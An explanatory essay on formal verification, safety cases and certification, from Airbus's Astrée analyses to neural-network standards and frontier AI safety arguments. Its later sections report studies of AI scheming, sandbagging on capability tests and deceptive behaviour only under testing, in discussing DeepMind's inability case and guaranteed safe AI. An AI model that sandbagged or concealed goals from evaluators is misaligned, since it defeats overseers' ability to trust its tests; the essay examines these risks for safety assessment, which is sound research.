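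Many of the remaining alarms were for a possible division by zero in a function that interpolates between neighbouring entries in a table. The function divides by the difference between the two entries, which was always greater than 1 in the table the engineers examined. But Astrée tracked the positions of the two entries separately, so it included the case where both were the same entry and the difference was zero. The engineers configured Astrée to analyse each position in the table as a separate case, and the number of alarms fell to 11. Interval bounds on neural networks lose precision in the same way, and the same remedy applies.

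One of these 11 was real. The program read two sensor registers and calculated

$$\frac{460{,}800}{r_1 + r_2}$$

The program could divide by zero even though it had just checked the two readings and used a default value instead if either was below 25. It read the registers again for the division, and the hardware can change them at any time, so both could have fallen to zero after the check. A reviewer could easily have dismissed the alarm, because the check appears to guarantee that the sum is at least 50. A test would reveal the error only if the readings changed between the check and the second read.

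Delmas and Souyris report that an engineer who was not an expert in the tool eventually reduced the alarms to zero. They do not describe how the last 11 were eliminated. A better analysis alone could not have eliminated the one real alarm among them, so someone must have changed the program or justified a restriction on its inputs.

### Why Airbus investigated every alarm

Airbus used Astrée to prove that no run-time error could occur, and one unexplained alarm leaves that claim unproved. Checking a sample of the alarms would not have been enough, because if only one of the original 467 was real, engineers who checked ten at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding it.

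An alarm can also mask others. Delmas and Souyris give an example in which an array `t` has four elements, numbered 0 to 3, and `i` can be anything from 0 to 10:

1. The program sets `x` to 1.
2. It writes 0 to `t[i]`.
3. It divides 1 by `x`.

Astrée raises an alarm at step 2, because `i` may be too large. It then assumes the program stops if `i` is too large, so it continues with `i` between 0 and 3 and raises no alarm at step 3. In a real run with a larger `i`, step 2 could write past the end of the array and overwrite `x` with 0, and step 3 would then divide by zero.

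The absence of an alarm at step 3 is therefore a proof only if the alarm at step 2 is false. More generally, a program with no alarms on 99% of its lines is not 99% proved, because an error in the remaining lines could affect the others.

The engineers could clear a false alarm by making the analysis more precise or by proving by hand that the error can't occur in the real environment. Making the analysis more precise keeps the argument sound, but with a manual proof the argument is only as reliable as the engineer's reasoning. Delmas and Souyris describe such manual analyses as costly, time-consuming and error-prone.

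False alarms can lead reviewers to miss real violations. Suppose an analyser raises ten real alarms among thousands of false ones, and a tired reviewer recognises each real alarm with a probability of 95%. The reviewer has only about a 60% chance of catching all ten. Designers of cockpit alerts can reduce false alarms by making the alerts less sensitive, but doing that to an analyser would make it unsound.

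Delmas and Souyris warn that even after the analysis reaches zero false alarms, any change to the program may make the analysis too imprecise again. The tool's developers may then have to adapt it, so Airbus needed a close, continuing relationship with its supplier.

### Concurrent software

Astrée works well on control programs because they execute their steps in a fixed order. Many other aircraft programs have several threads, which share memory and can interrupt each other at almost any point. Two threads with ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders.

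AstréeA, an extension of Astrée, analyses each thread separately instead of examining every order in which the threads could run. It records the range of values each thread writes to each shared variable, then analyses every thread again, assuming that other threads' values may appear at any moment. It repeats this until it finds no new values.

This covers every possible order, but it discards information about which orders are possible. Suppose a thread reads a shared clock twice and subtracts the earlier reading from the later one. If AstréeA records only that the clock is between 0 and 1,000, it calculates that the result could be as low as −1,000 and raises an alarm. The alarm is false because the clock never runs backwards. The researchers removed such alarms by adding a component that tracks which variables other threads can only increase.

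Miné and Delmas report results for two large level C cockpit programs. The table also includes the sequential program from 2007:

| Program | Lines | Threads | Alarms remaining | Lines without alarms | Time per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control program (Astrée) | 200,000 | – | 0 | 100% | 6 hours |
| First cockpit program | 2.1 million | 15 | 1,095 | 99.94% | 24 hours |
| Second cockpit program, earlier version | 1.9 million | 11 | 8,573 | 99.56% | 154 hours |
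| Second cockpit program, later version | 2.1 million | 11 | 10,735 | 99.52% | 160 hours |

AstréeA originally raised over 12,000 alarms on the first cockpit program. The researchers reduced these to 1,095 by improving AstréeA and inserting 2,302 hints. Airbus engineers analysed the second program, which has a similar structure, and reused many of the hints. It received less specialised work, and still had eight to ten times as many alarms as the first.

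The percentages make these results look better than they are. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, one engineer would need 27 working weeks for the 1,095 alarms and more than five years for the 10,735. Most of the code in these programs is automatically generated and follows regular patterns. In the later version of the second program, handwritten code made up only about 8% of the total but contained roughly 60% of the alarms.

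AstréeA's soundness also depends on assumptions about the rest of the computer, including that all threads run on a single processor core. AstréeA also analyses programs without the actual operating system. For the first program, a hand-written model of about 3,900 lines replaced it, and the analysis is sound only if this model includes everything the real system can do. The model is short enough for engineers to review, and they can reuse it for other programs, but a mistake in it could cause AstréeA to miss violations in every program analysed with it.

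### How far applicants have used DO-333

By 2015, Airbus was using Astrée on level A programs of up to 650,000 lines, but only before certification. Miné and Delmas write that Airbus planned to claim credit for these analyses soon and that Astrée would first have to be qualified.

According to Miné and Delmas, Airbus was already earning certification credit for other formal analyses. It used abstract interpretation to calculate upper limits on memory use and running time, and program proofs to replace unit tests on some small programs. In one such use, which Moy dates to 2002, Airbus proved that software on the A380 airliner met its detailed requirements.

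Yet Moy wrote in 2017 that no certification project had acknowledged using DO-333, five years after its official adoption. This is compatible with the A380 work, which predates DO-333. Developers could claim credit under the previous standard by treating formal methods as an alternative method. New aircraft software also takes years to reach certification. Moy's statement covers only public acknowledgements, so some projects may have used DO-333 without announcing it.

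Moy blames the slow start on a lack of consensus about how to apply DO-333. A developer who replaces tests with proofs has to meet extra objectives, such as showing that the proofs cover the code as the tests would have, and early applicants had few examples to follow. Moy managed the SPARK product at the software company AdaCore, so had an interest in presenting its worked-out process as the solution. But the explanation fits the Airbus case, where Astrée had reached zero alarms on a real program by 2007 and still earned no certification credit eight years later.

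### What changes for machine learning

DO-178C assumes that people write requirements and then write code to satisfy them. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can trace an individual number back to a requirement.

Coverage also stops being useful for neural networks. The valve program needed one, two or four tests, depending on its level. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network performs essentially the same operations on every input, so one test can achieve 100% coverage. They also compare how American and European regulators have responded.

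The FAA is starting with individual projects. One of the first was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation does little harm. The FAA agreed in a formal document on what evidence would be acceptable, but did not relax any requirements for the network.

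EASA is writing general rules first. Its guidance introduces "learning assurance", which extends the usual process to cover training data and the trained model. Applicants must show that the network is robust and give a numerical bound on how well its performance carries over to new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially reject any application with a machine-learning component at level A or B. Developers can't avoid rejection by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

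EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA, it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, but not more autonomous ones. A second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The comment period closed in March 2026, but as of September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

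Formal methods could supply some of the evidence that EASA wants. EASA and Collins tested this on a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, which helps ground crews plan maintenance. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their 2023 report, which found that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better. Three such networks are now a benchmark in the annual verification competition, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

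To make the problem manageable, engineers proved properties of such an estimator around individual test points rather than for all inputs. Each proof can meet the DO-333 standard of soundness for its small region. But the claim that the network behaves well between these regions is statistical and depends on how well the test points represent real flights.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, is writing ED-324/ARP6983, which will be the closest equivalent to DO-178C for machine learning. According to the committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and only up to level C. The committee plans to cover other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second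 issue.

Airlines' current collision-avoidance software is normally level B, so the draft's level limit would probably exclude the ACAS Xu networks from that role. These networks are among those researchers have studied most, including years of work on verifying them.

The standard is also late. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. The final version appears not to have been published by early December. EASA had wanted the standard in time to support its own rules.

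Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a more basic concern, that the draft emphasizes the development process over the evaluation of the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

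The committee's slides describe a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But they also say that safety in machine learning amounts to performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error, which would bring back the numerical targets that DO-178C leaves out for software. A network that gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 uses might meet its threshold, but it isn't correct in the way a proved program is.

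Up to level C, measurement can help show whether a network meets its failure target. The target is at most one major failure per 100,000 flight hours, and about 300,000 hours without one would support that rate at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 airliners could log those hours in about a year by running the network without using its output. At level A, measurement would take far too long, and the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

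## From a verified property to a claim that deployment is safe

A verifier proves one precisely stated property, but the claim that a system is safe to deploy is much broader. A safety case needs further premises to get from the proof to that claim.

Suppose that a vehicle uses a camera and a neural network to recognise pedestrians. For each of 1,000 test photographs, a verifier has proved that the network's answer stays correct if every pixel value changes by at most two of its 256 levels. To conclude that the vehicle won't hit someone because the network overlooked them, the engineers have to accept four premises:

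- The specification captures the hazard, so a network that meets it does not overlook pedestrians.
- The environment model is right, so the vehicle meets only conditions that the engineers allowed for.
- The tool is right, so the network really has the property.
- The deployed system is the one that the verifier analysed.

If the engineers give each of the four premises a probability of 0.95, they can guarantee only that the probability of all four holding is at least 0.80. In the worst case, no two premises fail together, so the four 5% doubts add up to 20%. If the premises were independent, the joint probability would be about 0.81, and if all the doubts had a single cause, it would be 0.95. To guarantee 0.99, the engineers would have to cut the average doubt per premise to 0.25%.

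The remaining 20% is not the probability of an accident, because a vehicle can be safe even if the argument for its safety has a false premise. In that case, though, the proof is no longer a reason to believe that the vehicle is safe.

### When the specification misses the hazard

Fog shows how a correct proof can miss the hazard. Light fog mixes every pixel with the fog's own brightness. On a scale from 0 to 255, suppose that the fog has a brightness of 220 and contributes 5% of the light. A dark pixel with a value of 20 then becomes

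$$0.95 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 220 = 30$$

A pixel in this picture has changed by ten levels, but the specification allows a change of only two, so the network could miss a pedestrian here without contradicting the proof. A better verifier wouldn't help, because the engineers chose the wrong property to verify.

Such gaps are hard to avoid. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, a specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in operation, but in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs. Developers usually substitute small regions around the training examples, and an image of a foggy street may lie outside all of these regions.

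Conventional software has the same problem when its requirements are wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the cause. Two computers managed the fuel, and whichever seemed healthier controlled the pumps. Both had known faults, and the fault in the one in control kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

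Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to requirements that contained a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health. Proving that each program met those requirements would not have prevented the emergency. They recommend checking properties taken directly from the safety case, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system when they can't do so for its parts. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but a rule that the vehicle must keep a certain distance from people is easy to state. Proving that the vehicle obeys this rule, however, requires a model of how the vehicle, the road and the people behave, so some of the doubt moves from the specification to that model.

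### When the environment model is wrong

The engineers could add fog to the specification by requiring a correct answer at every fog level from 0 to 50%. This applies the same amount of fog to the whole picture, but real fog hides distant objects more. If each metre of fog lets through 97% of the light, the camera receives 74% of the light from a pedestrian 10 metres away and 22% from one 50 metres away. The network could satisfy the new specification and still miss the distant pedestrian.

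Space missions show how much risk a proof can leave uncovered. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but the result didn't cover the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

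Small errors in an environment model also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If a verifier proves that a plan is safe for $n$ steps in the model, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of no errors is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only about 37% over 10,000. A system that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours.

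### When the tool or the deployed system differs

Bugs and rounding have led real verifiers to certify false properties, as described earlier. Even a correct proof may be about a different system from the one in the vehicle.

Most verifiers read a network in a standard file format called ONNX, so they analyse a translation of the network rather than the original. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations mean. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no proper mathematical specification.

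The safety claim also depends on the software around the network, which usually includes a program that converts the camera's picture into the numbers the network receives. If this program doubled the contrast, a change of two levels at the camera would become a change of four at the network, outside the range the proof covers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between real-world quantities and network inputs the "embedding gap".

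### How tests can support a proof

Road tests can check all these premises together, because they use the installed system in real conditions. A test drive in fog could reveal the pedestrian detector's weakness even if nobody had thought of fog. But the proof covers far more combinations of pixel changes than anyone could test.

The Bayesian calculation from the section on testing shows how much tests can add. Suppose the engineers start with a probability of 0.80 that all four premises hold. If they all hold, the detector never fails. If any is false, it fails at least once per 1,000 uses on average. After 3,000 clean tests under real operating conditions, the probability that all the premises hold rises to about 0.988. If a false premise would instead cause a failure only once per million uses, the same tests leave the probability at about 0.80. Tests can therefore catch failures caused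 by common fog, but they are likely to miss those caused by a rare combination of fog, low sun and a dirty lens.

### A tested system with a possibly perfect backup

Engineers can also apply the two kinds of evidence to separate parts of a system. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea after work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, or "channels". One is a complex program of about 100,000 lines, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. The other is much simpler and doesn't depend on software. Either channel can shut down the reactor.

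As with separately written programs, engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels, because some situations are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby found that engineers may multiply if they use a different number for the simple channel. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. Then

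$$P(\text{both channels fail}) \;\le\; p_A \times p_B$$

Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. We cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect was settled when engineers built it, so it is independent of whether A fails in a given situation. We can therefore multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect to get an upper bound on the probability that both fail.

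The bound holds under these conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe without the other, and they share almost no equipment.
- "Perfect" means that B never has a critical failure from a design fault. A proof that B meets its specification isn't enough, because the specification may be wrong.
- The assessors know $p_A$ and $p_B$, or their doubts about one are independent of their doubts about the other.

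The last condition is often false. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the reactor, assessors should also worry about B. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate probability $C$ and assume that the system always fails if they are justified. The bound becomes

$$C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

In their example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and $C$ is 1 in 100,000. The bound is then about 2 in 100,000. To support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by testing A alone, engineers would need about 100 times as many failure-free tests as for 1 in 1,000.

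Shared doubts soon limit how low the bound can go. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but $C$ would keep the bound at about 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby suggest this value of $C$ partly because British nuclear guidance recommends the same limit for claims about common causes of failure.

If the case for B's perfection rests on the four premises from the pedestrian example, each with a probability of 0.95, $p_B$ could be as high as 0.20. The backup would then improve the guarantee by only a factor of five. If the 5% doubt about the specification applied to both channels, it would belong in $C$, and the bound would exceed 5%. This bound is very cautious because it assumes that a misunderstood hazard causes a failure on every demand, which would rarely happen. Even so, a backup adds little if it has the same mistaken specification.

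Another method works even when the assessors' doubts are related. Suppose they are 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too. They can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The method gives a confidence bound, not the overall probability of failure.

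The weakest input is $p_B$. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience estimating the probability that a system is imperfect, and they chose 1 in 100 to be conservative. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) returned to the problem of related doubts, which the original result had left unsolved. A second channel also adds false alarms, since either channel can shut down the reactor unnecessarily.

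### Inability arguments for frontier AI

Developers can rarely claim possible perfection for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, because harm has no agreed formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler specification, such as a list of forbidden topics, may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises to satisfy it.

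Developers can avoid defining every harmful output by arguing from inability, which means claiming that a model is safe because it lacks an ability that serious harm would require. Google DeepMind published such a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of itself and its circumstances.
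2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tasks designed to measure them.

Inability arguments rely on proxy tasks because nobody can safely test the real harm. A model that succeeds at a proxy task has demonstrated an ability, but a model that has the ability may still fail because of a poor prompt, too few tools or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Inability arguments therefore have the same weakness as a failed search for counterexamples.

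Testing two abilities gives some protection against a misleading result. Gemini did poorly on both sets of tasks, so the conclusion in the second step is false only if both results are misleading. The protection is weak if both results tend to be wrong together, as can happen with verifiers that share code. This would happen if a model sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, whenever it recognised a test.

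### What outside reviewers found

Six reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded the support for narrow claims about the tasks and for the broader claims that matter in deployment:

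| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The tests give weaker support to the claim that deployment is safe because a deployed model may have tools and accumulated context that it lacked during testing. The reviewers also found that the situational-awareness tests were narrow and that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggests. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging by the model.

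These grades are judgments, and the reviewers gave no numerical estimates because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but said its outputs "were not directly useful". Their finding is still informative because it identifies the step from the tests to deployment as the main weakness, and better scores on the same tests would not fix that.

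The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents in which a single change got past ordinary controls. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

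The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both accidents show that ordinary oversight can miss a very damaging change, which is enough to return the burden of proof to DeepMind. Neither involved deliberate concealment, so they don't show how much stealth a saboteur would need.

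DeepMind's safety case also leaves basic terms open. It doesn't define "severe harm" or specify whether the system includes tools and long-term memory. It applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a small research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or wrote it only as research. They still praised the company for publishing the tests and an unusually clear argument, which made their criticism possible.

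An inability argument can also become outdated. Developers are trying to build models with situational awareness and the ability to act independently, because these abilities make products more useful. Claims of low situational awareness are already harder to defend for newer models, which often consider whether they are being tested. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating in advance what behaviour would invalidate the safety case.

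### How developers build their cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that the problem begins before testing. In established safety engineering, a team starts a safety case early in development, lists the hazards, records how each design decision reduces them, and maintains the case until the system goes out of service. People working on frontier AI mostly start with a finished model and argue that tests revealed no unacceptable behaviour.

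Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, not just because the engines passed their final tests. For a language model, reducing risk during development might mean changing the training data to limit what the model knows about chemical or biological weapons. They also criticise one published template for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without an argument that connects the two.

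Engineers understand how a thicker turbine blade affects the risk of fracture much better than they understand how a training decision affects a model's behaviour. A record of careful development is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for an engine. But it can still reveal risks that final tests miss, such as a training method that rewarded the model for concealing its reasoning.

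Developers' frameworks rely heavily on tests. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Barrett and colleagues examined, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. Tests determine whether a model has reached an earlier alert threshold. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below this threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the critical level. This assumption is a prediction about how fast capabilities grow, and it needs separate evidence.

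DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks also include safety cases, so they allow for written arguments as well as test scores. The independent evaluator METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind's safety case on scheming rests on behavioural tests, published research and reasoning about threats, with no formal proof about the model.

Companies that build products on these models have even less to base a safety case on. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that frontier developers don't supply customers with a safety case for the model itself. A robotics company that uses a model to write safety-critical code would have to construct that part of its safety case itself, as an outsider.

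### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide quantitative guarantees instead of arguments based mainly on tests. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if its guarantee comes from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model.

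The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. It can be a proof that a harmful event never occurs in the model, or an upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | A weak version | A stronger version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
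| Specification | Instructions in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | A complete formal account of what humans want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure | A proof short enough for people to check |

They argue against relying on tests because powerful AI systems are likely to change the conditions in which they operate, and a deceptive system could behave well only when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

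They recommend guarantees as part of a portfolio that also includes testing. Some of their examples are modest, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted locations. Others are very ambitious, such as an AI system that designs ways to stabilise the climate.

### Objections and replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because developers still have to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks they would do better to study the threats directly. Dickson adds that proofs apply to symbols, whereas the most serious AI threats involve people, biology and societies, which nobody can model precisely.

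*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. The model can over-approximate the real system, as incomplete verifiers do with a network's outputs. A proof about the model then also holds for the real system, but the over-approximation causes some false alarms.

The reply is logically correct, but it leaves engineers with a difficult choice. Suppose a car's world model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a half-second reaction and hard braking, the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so the verifier could never prove that it is safe to pass within that distance of a pedestrian at this speed, even on an ordinary street. If the engineers instead assume that people on the pavement stay there, the proof becomes possible but the model is sometimes false. A useful guarantee needs a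 model broad enough to be true but narrow enough to permit normal driving, and nobody knows how often such a model exists.

DNA screening is the most specific point of disagreement. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body over several years. The response proposes a much smaller calculation that checks whether any protein from the virus could help it enter a human cell. This check would raise false alarms on some useful gene therapies. The proposal answers Dickson's point about simulation but not the point about specification, because Dickson also mentions sequences that someone could insert into human cells with gene-editing tools, and a check on how viruses enter cells would not cover those.

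Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that world models should be feasible, because if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a safety guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose, while an attacker needs only one plan that works, perhaps in a part of the world that is easy to predict.

They also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can challenge an assumption they can see, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true. If a developer writes down four premises, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all four are true is still only guaranteed to be at least 0.80.

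Runtime monitoring is a better answer to errors in the world model. A monitor would compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup controller when they diverge. The verifier then needs to prove only that the backup can still recover over the next few steps, so model errors have less time to accumulate. This works for a power grid or a vehicle that has a safe state to return to. It helps little with harms that nobody can undo, such as the publication of a weapon design.

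The two sides disagree less about language models than their papers' titles suggest. The response concedes that guaranteed safe AI isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. It recommends the method for well-understood domains, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and for securing software. Dickson also supports formal verification of software, but rejects the idea that it could guarantee that AI systems behave well in the physical world.

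### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues called the specialised labour of writing proofs a major obstacle and predicted that AI could do much of it. The AI-written security software described earlier shows that AI progress has since greatly reduced this obstacle.

Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, the main public programme in this area, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that because frontier models had improved faster than the programme's designers expected, the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools and would expand the tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a toolkit with which "fleets of AI agents" could produce formally verified work.

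Most tests of AI-written proofs start with a property someone has already chosen. In the main task of *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model receives a specification and fills in missing code and proofs until a verifier accepts the result. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) notes that some specifications in such problems just repeat the algorithm. A proof against such a specification shows that the program follows the algorithm, but not that the algorithm does what its users need.

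Researchers are also working on the link between the proof and the deployed code. *AutoSpec* (2026) mechanically translates programs from the programming language Rust into Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. AI agents then verify the translation. This makes the proof less likely to be about a simplified copy of the program, though users must still trust the translator.

The environment in which verified code runs can also contain bugs. *FVSpec* (2026) cites a blog post titled "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug", which describes running a verified file-compression library on many automatically generated inputs. These tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that executes Lean programs. The proof covered only the library and assumed that the runtime was correct.

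In the pedestrian example, an AI system that made the proof completely reliable would raise the guaranteed probability from 0.80 to 0.85. The remaining 0.15 reflects doubt about the specification, the environment model and the match with the deployed system. AI can help reduce this doubt too, for instance by suggesting situations that the specification leaves out. But no program can confirm that a list of hazards is complete, whereas a proof checker can automatically reject a faulty proof.

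ARIA's new priorities fit this pattern. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity, where engineers can often state the property they want, such as the absence of a particular class of memory error, without modelling human behaviour. ARIA's revised thesis still includes the question of how to expand the types of systems that people can model and specify formally.

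## How regulators and labs should weigh false alarms against missed violations

Even a good safety case leaves some doubt, so whoever decides on deployment has to choose how much doubt to accept. That choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a missed violation could kill many people and a false alarm would delay a product by a month, even a small chance of a violation is too much.

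### The decision threshold

Let $p$ be the probability, given all the evidence, that a system is unsafe. Let $L$ be the cost of deploying an unsafe system and $B$ the cost of withholding a safe one. Deploying then has an expected cost of $pL$, and withholding has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. Deploying is the better choice when

$$pL < (1-p)B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

| Cost of a missed violation, in false alarms ($L/B$) | Deploy only if the probability of a violation is below |
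|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 6.25% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

The argument for the pedestrian detector in the previous section left up to 20% doubt. If the detector's engineers treated all of that doubt as the probability that it is unsafe, they could justify deploying it only if a missed violation were less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

The same formula explains the 93.75% threshold in the neural network verification competition. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so $B$ is 10 and $L$ is 150. Answering therefore raises its expected score only when the chance of error is below 10/160, or 6.25%.

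This penalty works only if somebody notices the mistake. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the burden of proof is on a tool that reports a violation, so a false "proved" earns 10 points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. If the other tools find one with probability $d$, the expected score for answering "proved" is

$$10 - 160\,p\,d$$

With $d$ at 50%, a tool can answer "proved" with up to a 12.5% chance of being wrong and not lose points on average. If $d$ is below 6.25%, it gains points on average by answering "proved" every time. Before the organisers rescaled the scores, SobolBox gained 2,040 points from its 204 sampling-based "proved" verdicts and lost 300 for its two incorrect results.

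If only one in ten unsafe deployments is discovered, a regulator that sets the fine equal to the harm deters developers only a tenth as much as it should.

### A thousand systems

Suppose 1,000 systems await approval and 50 are unsafe. A regulator can use a sound verifier, which misses no unsafe systems but rejects 40% of the safe ones, or a test, which misses 20% of the unsafe systems and rejects 2% of the safe ones.

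| Policy | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 50 | 0 | $50L$ |
| Test | 10 | 19 | $10L + 19B$ |
| Sound verifier | 0 | 380 | $380B$ |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 950 | $950B$ |

The verifier blocks 361 more safe systems than the test does, and 10 more unsafe ones. It is the better choice only if a missed violation is worse than about 36 false alarms.

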